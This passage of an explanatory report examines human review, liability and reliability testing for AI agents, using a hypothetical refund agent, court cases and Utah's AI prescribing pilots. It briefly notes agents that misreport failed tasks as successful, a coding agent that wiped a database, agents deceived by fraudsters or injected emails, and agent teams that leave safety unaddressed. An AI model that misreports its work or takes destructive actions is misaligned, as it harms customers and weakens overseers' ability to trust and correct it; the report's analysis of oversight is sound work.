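Using AI to review didn't solve the problem. Most respondents said it made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it found it slightly harder to keep up with the volume than those who didn't, probably because the people with the longest queues turn to AI for help.

### Why checkers miss errors

The refund model's catch rate of 80% may be too high. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the ratings that were off by four points and 29% of those off by two.

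If the retailer's clerks performed like this and redid every refund they objected to, checking every refund would be cheapest only if the agent's success rate were between 95.9% and 96.8%. Below that range, having clerks do the work themselves would cost less, and above it, paying the refunds unchecked would. Real clerks would probably do better, because comparing a delivery date with a policy is easier than judging a teaching video, but the retailer would have to plant some errors of its own to find out.

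People miss many errors even when no AI is involved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes trials of scientific peer review in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine.

AI can make this worse through automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical evidence, including an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to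 46% among very experienced ones.

An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain detected 71% of a set of cancers unaided, but only 39% when they worked with an AI system that had failed to mark those cancers. If the refund agent highlights suspicious orders, clerks may look less carefully at the rest.

These were small experiments with far more errors than a working system would make, and no patient depended on the answers. But training may not be enough to fix the problem. In a trial of 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, those who received faulty advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. People also seem to defer to other people much as they do to AI. In another experiment, wrong advice did about as much damage when physicians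 thought it came from a human expert.

Rare errors are probably harder to catch than the frequent ones in these experiments, because people who search for something rare tend to miss it more often. Checking 2,000 refunds a day at 4 minutes each takes 133 hours, which is full-time work for about 18 clerks. If the agent is right 98.7% of the time, each clerk reads about 110 proposals a day, of which one or two are wrong.

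Those one or two will usually look fine. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced silent defects, meaning faulty code with no visible sign of failure. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed a defect. Many ran generic checks that could not have exposed it, and some misread evidence of it. An agent writes up a wrong refund as neatly as a right one, so a supervisor doesn't get the warning that a clerk's messy handwriting or half-finished form might once have given.

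Reviewers may also become less careful with experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in open-source projects, 11,429 reviews in all. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. The study didn't measure the code's quality, so it can't show whether the reviewers became less careful or the agents got better.

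Lijo could separate them because he controlled the error rate, although his checkers were also AI models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs written by a smaller model, and could look up each figure in the original filings. In one test, 30% of the briefs contained an error. When the reviewer knew this, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. It corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so the failures came entirely from lookups it didn't make.

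The reviewer's prompt set the loss from a missed error at 600 minutes, so this misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. A clerk who hears that the new agent is "nearly perfect" might make the same mistake, though people may respond less mechanically than a model.

Customers may not benefit when an agent improves, even if the person checking its work is well informed. In Lijo's mathematical model, people check each item until another minute would cost more than it is likely to save. As the agent improves, they spend less time on each item, and the rate of missed errors stays the same until the agent is good enough to need no check. The retailer would save clerk time, but customers would get as many wrong refunds as before.

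### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

Checking everything is wasteful if the agent is rarely wrong. In another of Lijo's tests, the reviewer looked up every figure in 20 briefs and found nothing to correct. Using the smaller model with the reviewer cost 2.2 times as much as having the larger model write the briefs alone.

The retailer could instead have its clerks check only some refunds. Suppose the agent gets 98% right, so 40 of the day's 2,000 refunds are wrong, and the other costs stay the same.

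| Refunds that clerks check | Hours of checking a day | Wrong refunds that take effect | Cost per refund, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 9.0 |
| All | 133 | 8 | 6.8 |
| A random fifth | 27 | 34 | 8.6 |
| A fifth that contains 80% of the errors | 27 | 14 | 4.9 |

The last two rows take the same amount of work but differ in discrimination, which is how well the agent's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. If the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the agent needs a discrimination score of about 0.89 for 80% of its errors to fall in the least confident fifth of its answers. GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 on the airline tasks, so only about half of its errors would fall there. Each refund would then take 6.8 minutes, the same as checking everything, and about 25 wrong refunds a day would go through instead of 8.

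The retailer can also choose which refunds to check by how much an error would cost, which needs no confidence score. At a 2% error rate, a 4-minute check that catches 80% of errors is worthwhile only if a missed error would cost more than 265 minutes of staff wages. Sending refunds above $50 to a clerk is a rough version of this approach.

Open-source projects already seem to decide which agent changes to review based on risk. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that sometimes accept agents' changes without review. These projects skipped review for 69% of changes to tests but only 25% of bug fixes. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of agents' pull requests to popular projects had no recorded review, though someone may have read them without commenting.

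The best test of selective checking comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI. The AI system, which wasn't a language model, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, and one read each of the rest (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

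With AI, about 90% of breast screening examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That averages 1.1 readings per examination instead of two, which fits the measured 44% drop in reading workload. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and was equally good at clearing healthy women. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it).

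So radiologists can be prone to automation bias in an experiment and still do better with AI overall. The AI system also marked suspicious areas for them, though, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from sorting the examinations. The trial supports sending doubtful cases to a second person. But every examination had at least one human reader, so it didn't test letting AI handle the rest alone, as the retailer would if it paid refunds without a human check.

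Some ordinary checking of the unflagged cases therefore seems wise. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their target if reviewers checked only the flagged cases, and 25 did if ordinary review also continued. When the AI flagged every error it could detect, these numbers rose only to 21 and 27, because there were some kinds of error it could not detect.

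### Work that is quick to verify

An agent can be worth using at a much lower success rate if its errors are easy to find. If clerks caught every error, the checked refund agent would cost 5 + 15e, which is less than the clerk costs at any success rate above 27%. The threshold is as high as 88.0% mainly because the check misses some errors.

Code with good tests comes close to this. Suppose a programming task takes a person two hours, and running the agent, running the tests and skimming the result takes 15 minutes. If the tests catch every faulty change and the programmer redoes those tasks by hand, the agent saves time on average at any success rate above 12.5%. If the tests miss one faulty change in twenty, and each of those takes ten hours to fix, the threshold rises to 27%. A team might therefore gain from a coding agent that fails half the time, even though the retailer loses money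 on a refund agent that is right 85% of the time.

Tests can't catch faults that nobody thought to test for. One of the developers Newman and colleagues interviewed described an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem but broke the way nearly everybody views their mail. The team noticed only after the change had been merged. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' changes tend either to be accepted right away or to fail repeatedly. A team therefore also needs a rule for when to give up on a change.

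The retailer can't write a test that proves a customer deserves a refund, but it can make each proposal faster to check. The proposal could show the delivery date, the price paid and the relevant sentence of the policy, all taken directly from the retailer's records. If that cut the check from 4 minutes to 1 without lowering the catch rate, each refund handled by an agent with a 95% success rate would require 6.6 minutes of work instead of 9.6. Raising the agent's success rate to 98% without speeding up the check would save slightly less time.

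## Who answers for an agent's mistakes?

Anna Martin's kettle leaks, and the refund agent proposes to pay her $60. It confuses her with another customer, Alan Martin, and selects his card. A clerk approves the proposal and the money goes to Alan. The retailer still owes Anna $60. It can ask Alan to return the money, but pursuing this would probably cost more than $60 in staff time.

Anna should therefore eventually get her refund, and the retailer bears the loss. It may try to pass the loss on to the vendor that sold it the agent, the developer of the model or its insurer, and it may also blame the clerk.

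### What a company owes for its chatbot's promises

The best-known ruling concerns a chatbot's false promise. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied, but the airline refused. Its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, ruled out requests made after the trip.

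The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls this "a remarkable submission", since it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. (The two fares listed in the decision add up to C$10 more than the total it uses, so Moffatt seems to have received C$10 too little.)

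The same reasoning should apply to a refund agent that promises a customer money. But the ruling came from a small-claims tribunal, so other courts don't have to follow it, and Air Canada defended itself badly. It gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and it relied on contract terms without producing them. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline had failed to take reasonable care and that it was reasonable to believe the chatbot. A customer who tricks an agent into promising $5,000 for a kettle would struggle to show that believing the promise was reasonable. No vendor took part in the case, so the ruling doesn't settle whether Air Canada could have recovered the money from whoever supplied the chatbot.

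German courts have since reached similar conclusions. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a beauty clinic whose chatbot had wrongly described its two managing directors as medical specialists. Härting's *A Chatbot Gone Astray* explains that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) notes that the court allowed an appeal, and suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for their chatbots' statements. In June another German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check for themselves.

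### When the agent acts

Those cases are all about information. Much less law covers agents that act, and the most important recent ruling is about hacking rather than compensation.

Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity that it didn't allow this, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission. The court read "whoever" to mean a person, and considered the assistant a tool. The user's browser contacted Amazon's servers, while Perplexity's servers only analysed screenshots and returned instructions. The court therefore concluded that the user,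 not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon.

If other courts extended this reasoning to the Martins' refund, they would treat the retailer as having paid Alan itself, using the agent as a tool. That would be a big extension, though. The court wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left open whether the result would change if the developer's own servers contacted the website. Two weeks later, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw.

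California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. DLA Piper points out that they can still dispute causation, foreseeability and how much of the fault was theirs. The retailer could argue that the vendor's software mixed up the Martins, but not that the agent did it by itself.

Payment law assumes that a person exercises judgment when authorising a payment. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) describes a case in which a fraudster deceives a consumer's AI agent into paying. The payment may count as authorised even though the consumer never decided to make it. Rules that reimburse people who are tricked into paying don't obviously apply when the fraudster deceives their software instead.

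### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit human oversight duties, but companies don't have to meet them yet. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. It also names automation bias. Article 26 requires the company using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

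These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Companies will probably argue about whether switching to a newer model counts as a significant change.

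The listed uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Ordinary refunds are probably not among them, so the retailer could let its refund agent pay customers with no human oversight and not breach these articles. But an agent that screens applicants for the clerks' jobs would have to comply.

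The revised Product Liability Directive, which deals with compensation, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defects even if they weren't careless. A correction published in May 2026 clarified that the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Countries have to write it into national law first. According to Inside Privacy, only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so by August, though eight others had published bills.

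Anna can't use the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) to recover her $60, because it covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data, but not money sent to the wrong person. It could apply if a photo storage company's support agent deleted a customer's family pictures. The company might count as the manufacturer if it had developed the agent for its own use, and the model's developer could be liable as the maker of a defective component. No contract between the companies could limit what either owed the customer.

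The Directive also makes records valuable. Once a claimant has a plausible case, the company must disclose relevant evidence it holds, and if it doesn't, the court presumes the product was defective. A company that kept no logs has none to disclose, but the court can still presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

### What the vendor and the insurer will pay

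Between companies, the contract usually determines who bears the loss. Standard vendor contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees, according to an insurance industry report cited in *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026). Large customers can presumably negotiate better terms.

Suppose the retailer pays its vendor $2,000 a month, so the cap is $24,000. A faulty update then makes the agent issue 1,000 refunds of $60 twice each, overpaying customers by $60,000. Even if the vendor accepts all the blame, the retailer recovers only $24,000 and loses the other $36,000. At 2,000 refunds a day, the agent would overpay this much in half a day. In a pilot with 40 refunds a day, it would take 25 days, and somebody would surely notice before then.

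The cap isn't unreasonable from the vendor's side. The vendor earns $24,000 a year from the retailer and doesn't control its database, refund policy or payment limits. The model developer is even further removed and may have a contract only with the vendor.

Insurance could cover the remaining $36,000, but insurers are becoming more careful. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The definition, quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, includes any system that is trained on data and can "create content or responses", so it would apply to almost any language model, including the one in the refund agent.

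These exclusions would make little difference to the Martins' refund, however. They apply to bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. A misdirected payment is none of these. A retailer would be more likely to claim for it under an errors and omissions policy, which covers mistakes in a company's work. The insurer Berkley has introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for such policies and for policies that protect directors and officers.

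Nobody yet knows how many insurers will use such exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal (2026) that she expected insurers to adopt them quickly, though some might prefer to cover AI risks for a higher premium. Fenwick reports that some insurers already cover AI explicitly, but that exclusions are more common.

Insurance is also a poor fit for the errors that agents make most often. If the agent sends 20 wrong refunds a day, the retailer can predict the cost and will have to treat it as a running expense. The retailer needs insurance for rare disasters, like the one in which a coding agent wiped a database in nine seconds, but those are the hardest for an insurer to price.

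### The clerk who approved it

The clerk probably won't have to repay the $60, but she may get the blame. Her name is on the approval, and the retailer's rules require a person to check every refund.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, but that this protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with. Much of the later discussion focused on their errors.

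A clerk who reads proposals all day, nearly all of them correct, is in a similar position. If her screen shows only "A. Martin, kettle, $60", she can't tell that the card belongs to Alan. If her manager expects a decision every 20 seconds, she has no time to look it up. The retailer can then blame her for mistakes she had little chance of catching.

But a person who approves an error isn't always a scapegoat. If the screen showed two different addresses and the clerk had four minutes to compare them, she had control over the outcome and was partly responsible. Finding out whether she suffered the injustice Elish describes requires evidence of what she saw and what she was free to do.

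### Records, owners and the power to stop

The retailer needs a record of each run to work out what went wrong. The record should include the customer's message, every search result, the versions of the model and its instructions, the proposed payment, and what the clerk saw before approving it. The scaffold should write this record during the run. Asking the agent afterwards isn't enough, because agents that have paid twice usually report that the task went well.

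| What the record shows about the Martins' refund | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The order search returned Alan's card for Anna's order | Whoever maintains the database |
| The search returned both customers, and the agent picked one without checking the address | The vendor, or whoever wrote the agent's instructions |
| The agent began making this mistake after an untested change of model | Whoever approved the change |
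| The clerk's screen left out the addresses | Whoever designed the screen |
| The screen showed both addresses, and the clerk had time to read them | The clerk, along with whoever caused the original error |

Records don't help unless somebody acts on them. The retailer needs a named owner for the agent who receives the complaints, can order changes to the database and the instructions, and can switch the agent off without committee approval. If the IT department owns the agent, customer service owns the refund policy and finance owns the payments, each department can truthfully report that its part is working while Alan keeps receiving other people's money.

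The clerk who approves an agent's proposals must also be able to reject one without hurting her own productivity figures, and must know the refund policy well enough to recognise a bad proposal. Article 26 will require something close to this for high-risk systems, and a retailer could adopt it voluntarily.

### Agents that leave safety to each other

Teams of agents can also leave a problem unresolved because no agent takes responsibility for it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, all using Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No solution could meet both goals, so the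 agents had to choose between them.

In the teams, one agent acted as manager and gave each of eight programmers a part of the software. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict a team's behavior from the model's capability or from a test on a different task.

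The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The teams tested the complete software less often, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did. Across the five models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for a single agent's software than for a team's. Among runs that were alike in testing, discovery and attempted repairs, the difference was only 4 points.

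Telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap, and neither did having the agents review each other's work. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points on average. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager, which raised the share by 32 points.

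The explanation has weaker evidence than the remedy. Another Claude model judged from the transcripts whether agents had tested or fixed anything. It had to support its judgments with quotations, but it also had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased them. Testing and fixing also explained the gap much less clearly on the news task. All the models were Anthropic's, and the sepsis task's impossible goals make it unlike most office work.

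A retailer that uses separate agents for emails, policy and payments could still run a similar test, with and without a lead agent that checks whether the right customer got the right amount. The lead agent would not be legally accountable, because it can't compensate Anna or lose its job, so a person at the retailer would still have to answer for the result.

### Does unclear liability stop deployments?

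There is little direct evidence that fear of lawsuits keeps agent pilots from scaling. Many leaders told Deloitte that they couldn't trust and govern agents, and some companies told Sinch that they had withdrawn an agent over a missing audit trail. Both answers could equally reflect fear of lawsuits or fear of the mistakes themselves, and neither survey separated the two.

Many companies have deployed agents despite the uncertainty over liability, often without requiring human sign-off. The C$812 award in Moffatt was probably too small to deter many of them. Liability may have more effect on what companies allow agents to do than on whether they deploy them, since a $50 limit on unattended refunds also limits what the retailer can lose on each one.

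The law on companies' liability to customers is also clearer than the complaint suggests. Courts have mostly held companies responsible for what their chatbots tell people. It is less clear who reimburses the company afterwards, but settling that wouldn't necessarily lead to more deployments, because a retailer that learns it will bear every loss may become more cautious.

Insurance renewals offer a way to test whether liability affects how companies use agents. Policies expire in different months, so some companies will lose their cover for AI errors earlier than otherwise similar ones. If those companies cut back their agents first, liability matters. A survey could also ask whether a company would have launched its agent if the vendor had agreed to cover all losses. But a yes wouldn't show that reliability was irrelevant, because that promise would cost the vendor much less if its agent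 rarely paid the wrong person.

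## How many trials does it take to show that an agent is reliable enough?

In the cost model for human checking, the retailer could stop checking refunds once the agent's error rate fell below 1.3%. A pilot of 230 requests in which the clerks find no errors is just enough to show that the rate is below 1.3%, but only under conditions that real pilots rarely meet.

### From faultless cases to an error rate

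An agent with error rate e gets n independent cases in a row right with probability (1 − e)^n. At a 10% error rate, it would get through 20 cases without a mistake 12% of the time, so 20 good refunds are weak evidence. By convention, statisticians reject an error rate if it would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − e)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for e gives the 95% upper bound, the highest error rate that the result doesn't rule out:

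upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A single error during the test raises the number of cases needed by more than half.

| Errors seen | Upper bound | Cases needed to show a rate below 1.3% | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 230 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 365 | 47,500 |
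| 2 | 6.3/n | 485 | 63,000 |

At 40 refunds a day, the pilot reaches 230 cases in six days and 30,000 in just over two years. Full production would reach 30,000 in 15 days, but any errors in that time would affect real customers.

The 95% means that an agent with an error rate of exactly 1.3% would fail the test 95% of the time. If the retailer tests ten such agents, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes by luck. The retailer also has to choose the number of cases in advance. If it plans for 230 cases but extends the test to 365 whenever it sees one error, such an agent's chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.5%.

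A short test also rejects good agents. An agent with an error rate of 0.5%, well below the retailer's limit, completes 230 cases without an error only 32% of the time. A longer test that allows a few errors would pass such an agent more often.

### Why real pilots prove less than their count suggests

The formula assumes that the test cases are independent and drawn from the same mix as in production. If the 230 requests cover 23 products, with ten requests each, and the agent either succeeds on every request about a product or fails on all of them, the retailer has tested only 23 independent cases, and the bound is 12%. Running 46 requests five times each could also give 230 successes. But if the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given request, the repeats add no information, and the bound is 6.3%.

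Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy ran into this problem. The office can temporarily relax state rules so that a company can try out an AI product under supervision. In one pilot, an AI from the startup Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Doctronic could originally apply to leave the phase of full physician review after 250 prescriptions in total, but now needs 250 for each group of medications. If there were ten groups of equal size, the old rule would have let Doctronic apply after 25 cases in each, and even 25 cases without an error leave an upper bound of 11% on the error rate.

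If a pilot uses hand-picked cases, the bound applies only to the kinds of case it included. If gift cards and other excluded purchases make up 5% of the retailer's requests and the agent gets every one of them wrong, its overall error rate could be as high as 6.2%. Likewise, results from one task don't show how reliable an agent is at another. Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026), but in Utah the system only renews prescriptions and isn't allowed to change a treatment plan.

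Staff can also hide errors by correcting them. Suppose clerks catch 80% of the agent's errors, fix them without telling anyone, and the retailer counts only complaints from customers. With no complaints in 230 cases, the bound of 1.3% applies to the errors the clerks missed. The agent's own error rate could be five times as high, or 6.5%.

About three months into the Doctronic pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, so the lack of reports is, on its own, weak evidence of how the system would perform unsupervised. Doctronic's analysis of the cases in which its system and the practitioner disagreed is more useful evidence.

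Changes to the agent also make its earlier record less informative. If the builders rewrite its instructions after 100 faultless refunds, and it then handles another 130 without an error, the new version has a record of only 130 cases, which gives a bound of 2.3% on its error rate. Discarding the first 100 may be too strict if the change was tiny, but a small change to an instruction can have large effects. Pilots exist partly so that people can make such changes. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, includes the removal of a drug from Doctronic's list and clearer procedures for certain others among the pilot's "enhancements". Each may well have made the system safer while making the earlier results a little less relevant.

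### Cheap errors and severe ones

A single error rate gives every error the same weight. Suppose agent C gets the amount wrong by a few cents in 2% of refunds, and correcting each error takes a clerk 15 minutes. Agent D handles 9,999 of every 10,000 refunds correctly, but in the remaining one it emails a file of customers' addresses to a stranger, which does the retailer as much harm as losing 20,000 minutes of clerk time.

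Agent D makes 200 times fewer errors than agent C, but its errors take up 2 minutes per refund on average, compared with 0.3 for agent C. A test of 230 cases would also wrongly favour agent D, because it would have a 98% chance of a perfect score, while agent C would almost certainly make at least one error.

Averaging the time lost to errors is better than counting errors, but it can still mislead. At 2,000 refunds a day, an average loss of two minutes per refund would mean a data leak every five days, even though the average sounds tolerable. The retailer therefore needs to count severe errors separately and give them their own limit, much as Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their average.

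The retailer handles 730,000 refunds a year, so a limit of one severe error in 10,000 would allow 73 a year. If it could tolerate only one a year, it would need about 2.2 million cases without a severe error to show that the agent was good enough, which is three years of full production. Showing that severe errors happen less than once a year takes three years without one, whatever the volume.

### What aviation does instead

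Aviation has far stricter targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without such an error to show that it meets this target.

They also cite SIL 4, the strictest level in an international standard for industrial safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. They say it requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000, but for equipment that acts only when something goes wrong, the standard itself sets a range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. Showing a failure rate in that range by testing alone would take between 30,000 and 300,000 shutdowns without a failure.

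Engineers measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often the whole system will, rather than trying to show it by testing the whole system. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. For flight software, which doesn't wear out, regulators mainly look at how the developers specified, wrote and tested it.

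Little of this applies to a language model. Nobody has a table of failure rates for its parts. An email that misleads one copy of a model will often mislead another, so two copies don't work like two independent sensors. An aircraft part stays the same until somebody replaces it under controlled conditions, whereas a supplier may withdraw a model before the retailer has finished testing it. Fraudsters also look for the agent's weaknesses, so a rare error can become common once one of them learns how to cause it.

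The targets also depend on what is at stake. A billion-to-one standard makes sense for a crash that could kill hundreds of people, but it would be a waste of money for refunds that are wrong by a few cents.

The retailer can still copy the practice of making a severe failure impossible by design. With the $50 limit built into the refund tool, the retailer only has to test the tool, instead of running 30,000 cases to find out whether the agent would ever issue a $5,000 refund. It would also want a daily limit, since the agent could still lose $5,000 through 100 refunds of $50.

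### Utah's pilot of AI prescribing

In autumn 2026, Utah also allowed an AI to write new prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how the company, Nolla Health, will give its system more freedom over the year. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it. The system then prescribes on its own, and a physician reviews its decisions daily, until it reaches 500 patients. After that, physicians review a sample each week.

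If no errors occur in 100 cases, the upper bound on the error rate is 3%. With 500 error-free cases, it is 0.6%, which still allows six wrong prescriptions per 1,000 patients. If the treatment severely harmed one patient in 10,000, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no severe harm among the first 500.

Utah deals with severe harm mostly through restrictions. The system can prescribe only creams and other topical treatments from a list, not pills. Built-in rules, which Utah calls hard stops, exclude children, pregnant patients and people with severe acne, among others. A wrong choice of treatment will usually leave a patient with irritated skin for some weeks, so 0.6% may be good enough for ordinary errors.

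The hard stops need a different count, because only patients who should be stopped can test them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires "zero missed hard stops" before a pilot like this can move past full review. If 5 of the first 100 patients are pregnant and the system stops all five, the upper bound on its chance of missing a pregnant patient is 45%. If it stops all 25 pregnant patients among 500, the upper bound is still 11%. Nolla could get a much better estimate by running the system on several hundred invented patients who should be excluded, but this wouldn't show how many real patients don't mention a pregnancy or don't know about it yet.

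It is also unclear what would count as an error. The office's other condition is that physicians agree with the AI in at least 95% of cases. If they agreed in exactly 95 of 100 cases, the upper bound on the disagreement rate would be about 10%. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. At 96%, physicians would object to about four of the first 100 prescriptions on average, and the chance of no objections would be under 2%.

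Some of those objections will be matters of taste. The State of Utah reports that clinicians in the Doctronic pilot agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is encouraging, but it also means that agreement is too imprecise to detect an error rate of 0.6%. If two physicians disagree about one case in 25, somebody has to decide whether each disagreement with the AI was the AI's mistake, the physician's or neither's. Physicians can also miss the same problem as the system, and a bad reaction may appear only weeks after everyone has agreed on the treatment.

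Accounts of the pilot differ on how much review there will be. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes review by two independent physicians at the start, weekly reviews in the middle stage, and then monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions. At a 10% audit rate, the system would have to issue 3,000 prescriptions before physicians had reviewed 300, which is enough to bound the error rate at 1% if all 300 were correct. The office also requires companies to report severe harm within 24 hours, and such a report returns the system to full physician review. This limits how long a dangerous fault can continue after somebody notices it.

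The system may change during the year. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla and the state's licensing division, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lets the parties amend the safety protocol during the pilot. That is sensible for patients, but anyone who later adds up the year's prescriptions will need to know which version of the system issued each one.

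### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

A test records only whether each case went right or wrong. It could tell us more if it also measured how close each case came to going wrong. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, use this idea to predict failures in a large deployment from a much smaller test.

They start with a query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's answer to that query shows a certain bad behaviour. If an agent handling a particular refund request pays the wrong customer once in 10,000 runs, that request's elicitation probability is 0.01%, but a single run will almost certainly look safe. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

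To make the forecast, the researchers first convert each query's probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Finally, they extend the line to rarer queries than any in the test. Extreme value theory, which is used to study extremes such as record floods and heat waves, gives some reason to expect a straight line at the top end of many distributions.

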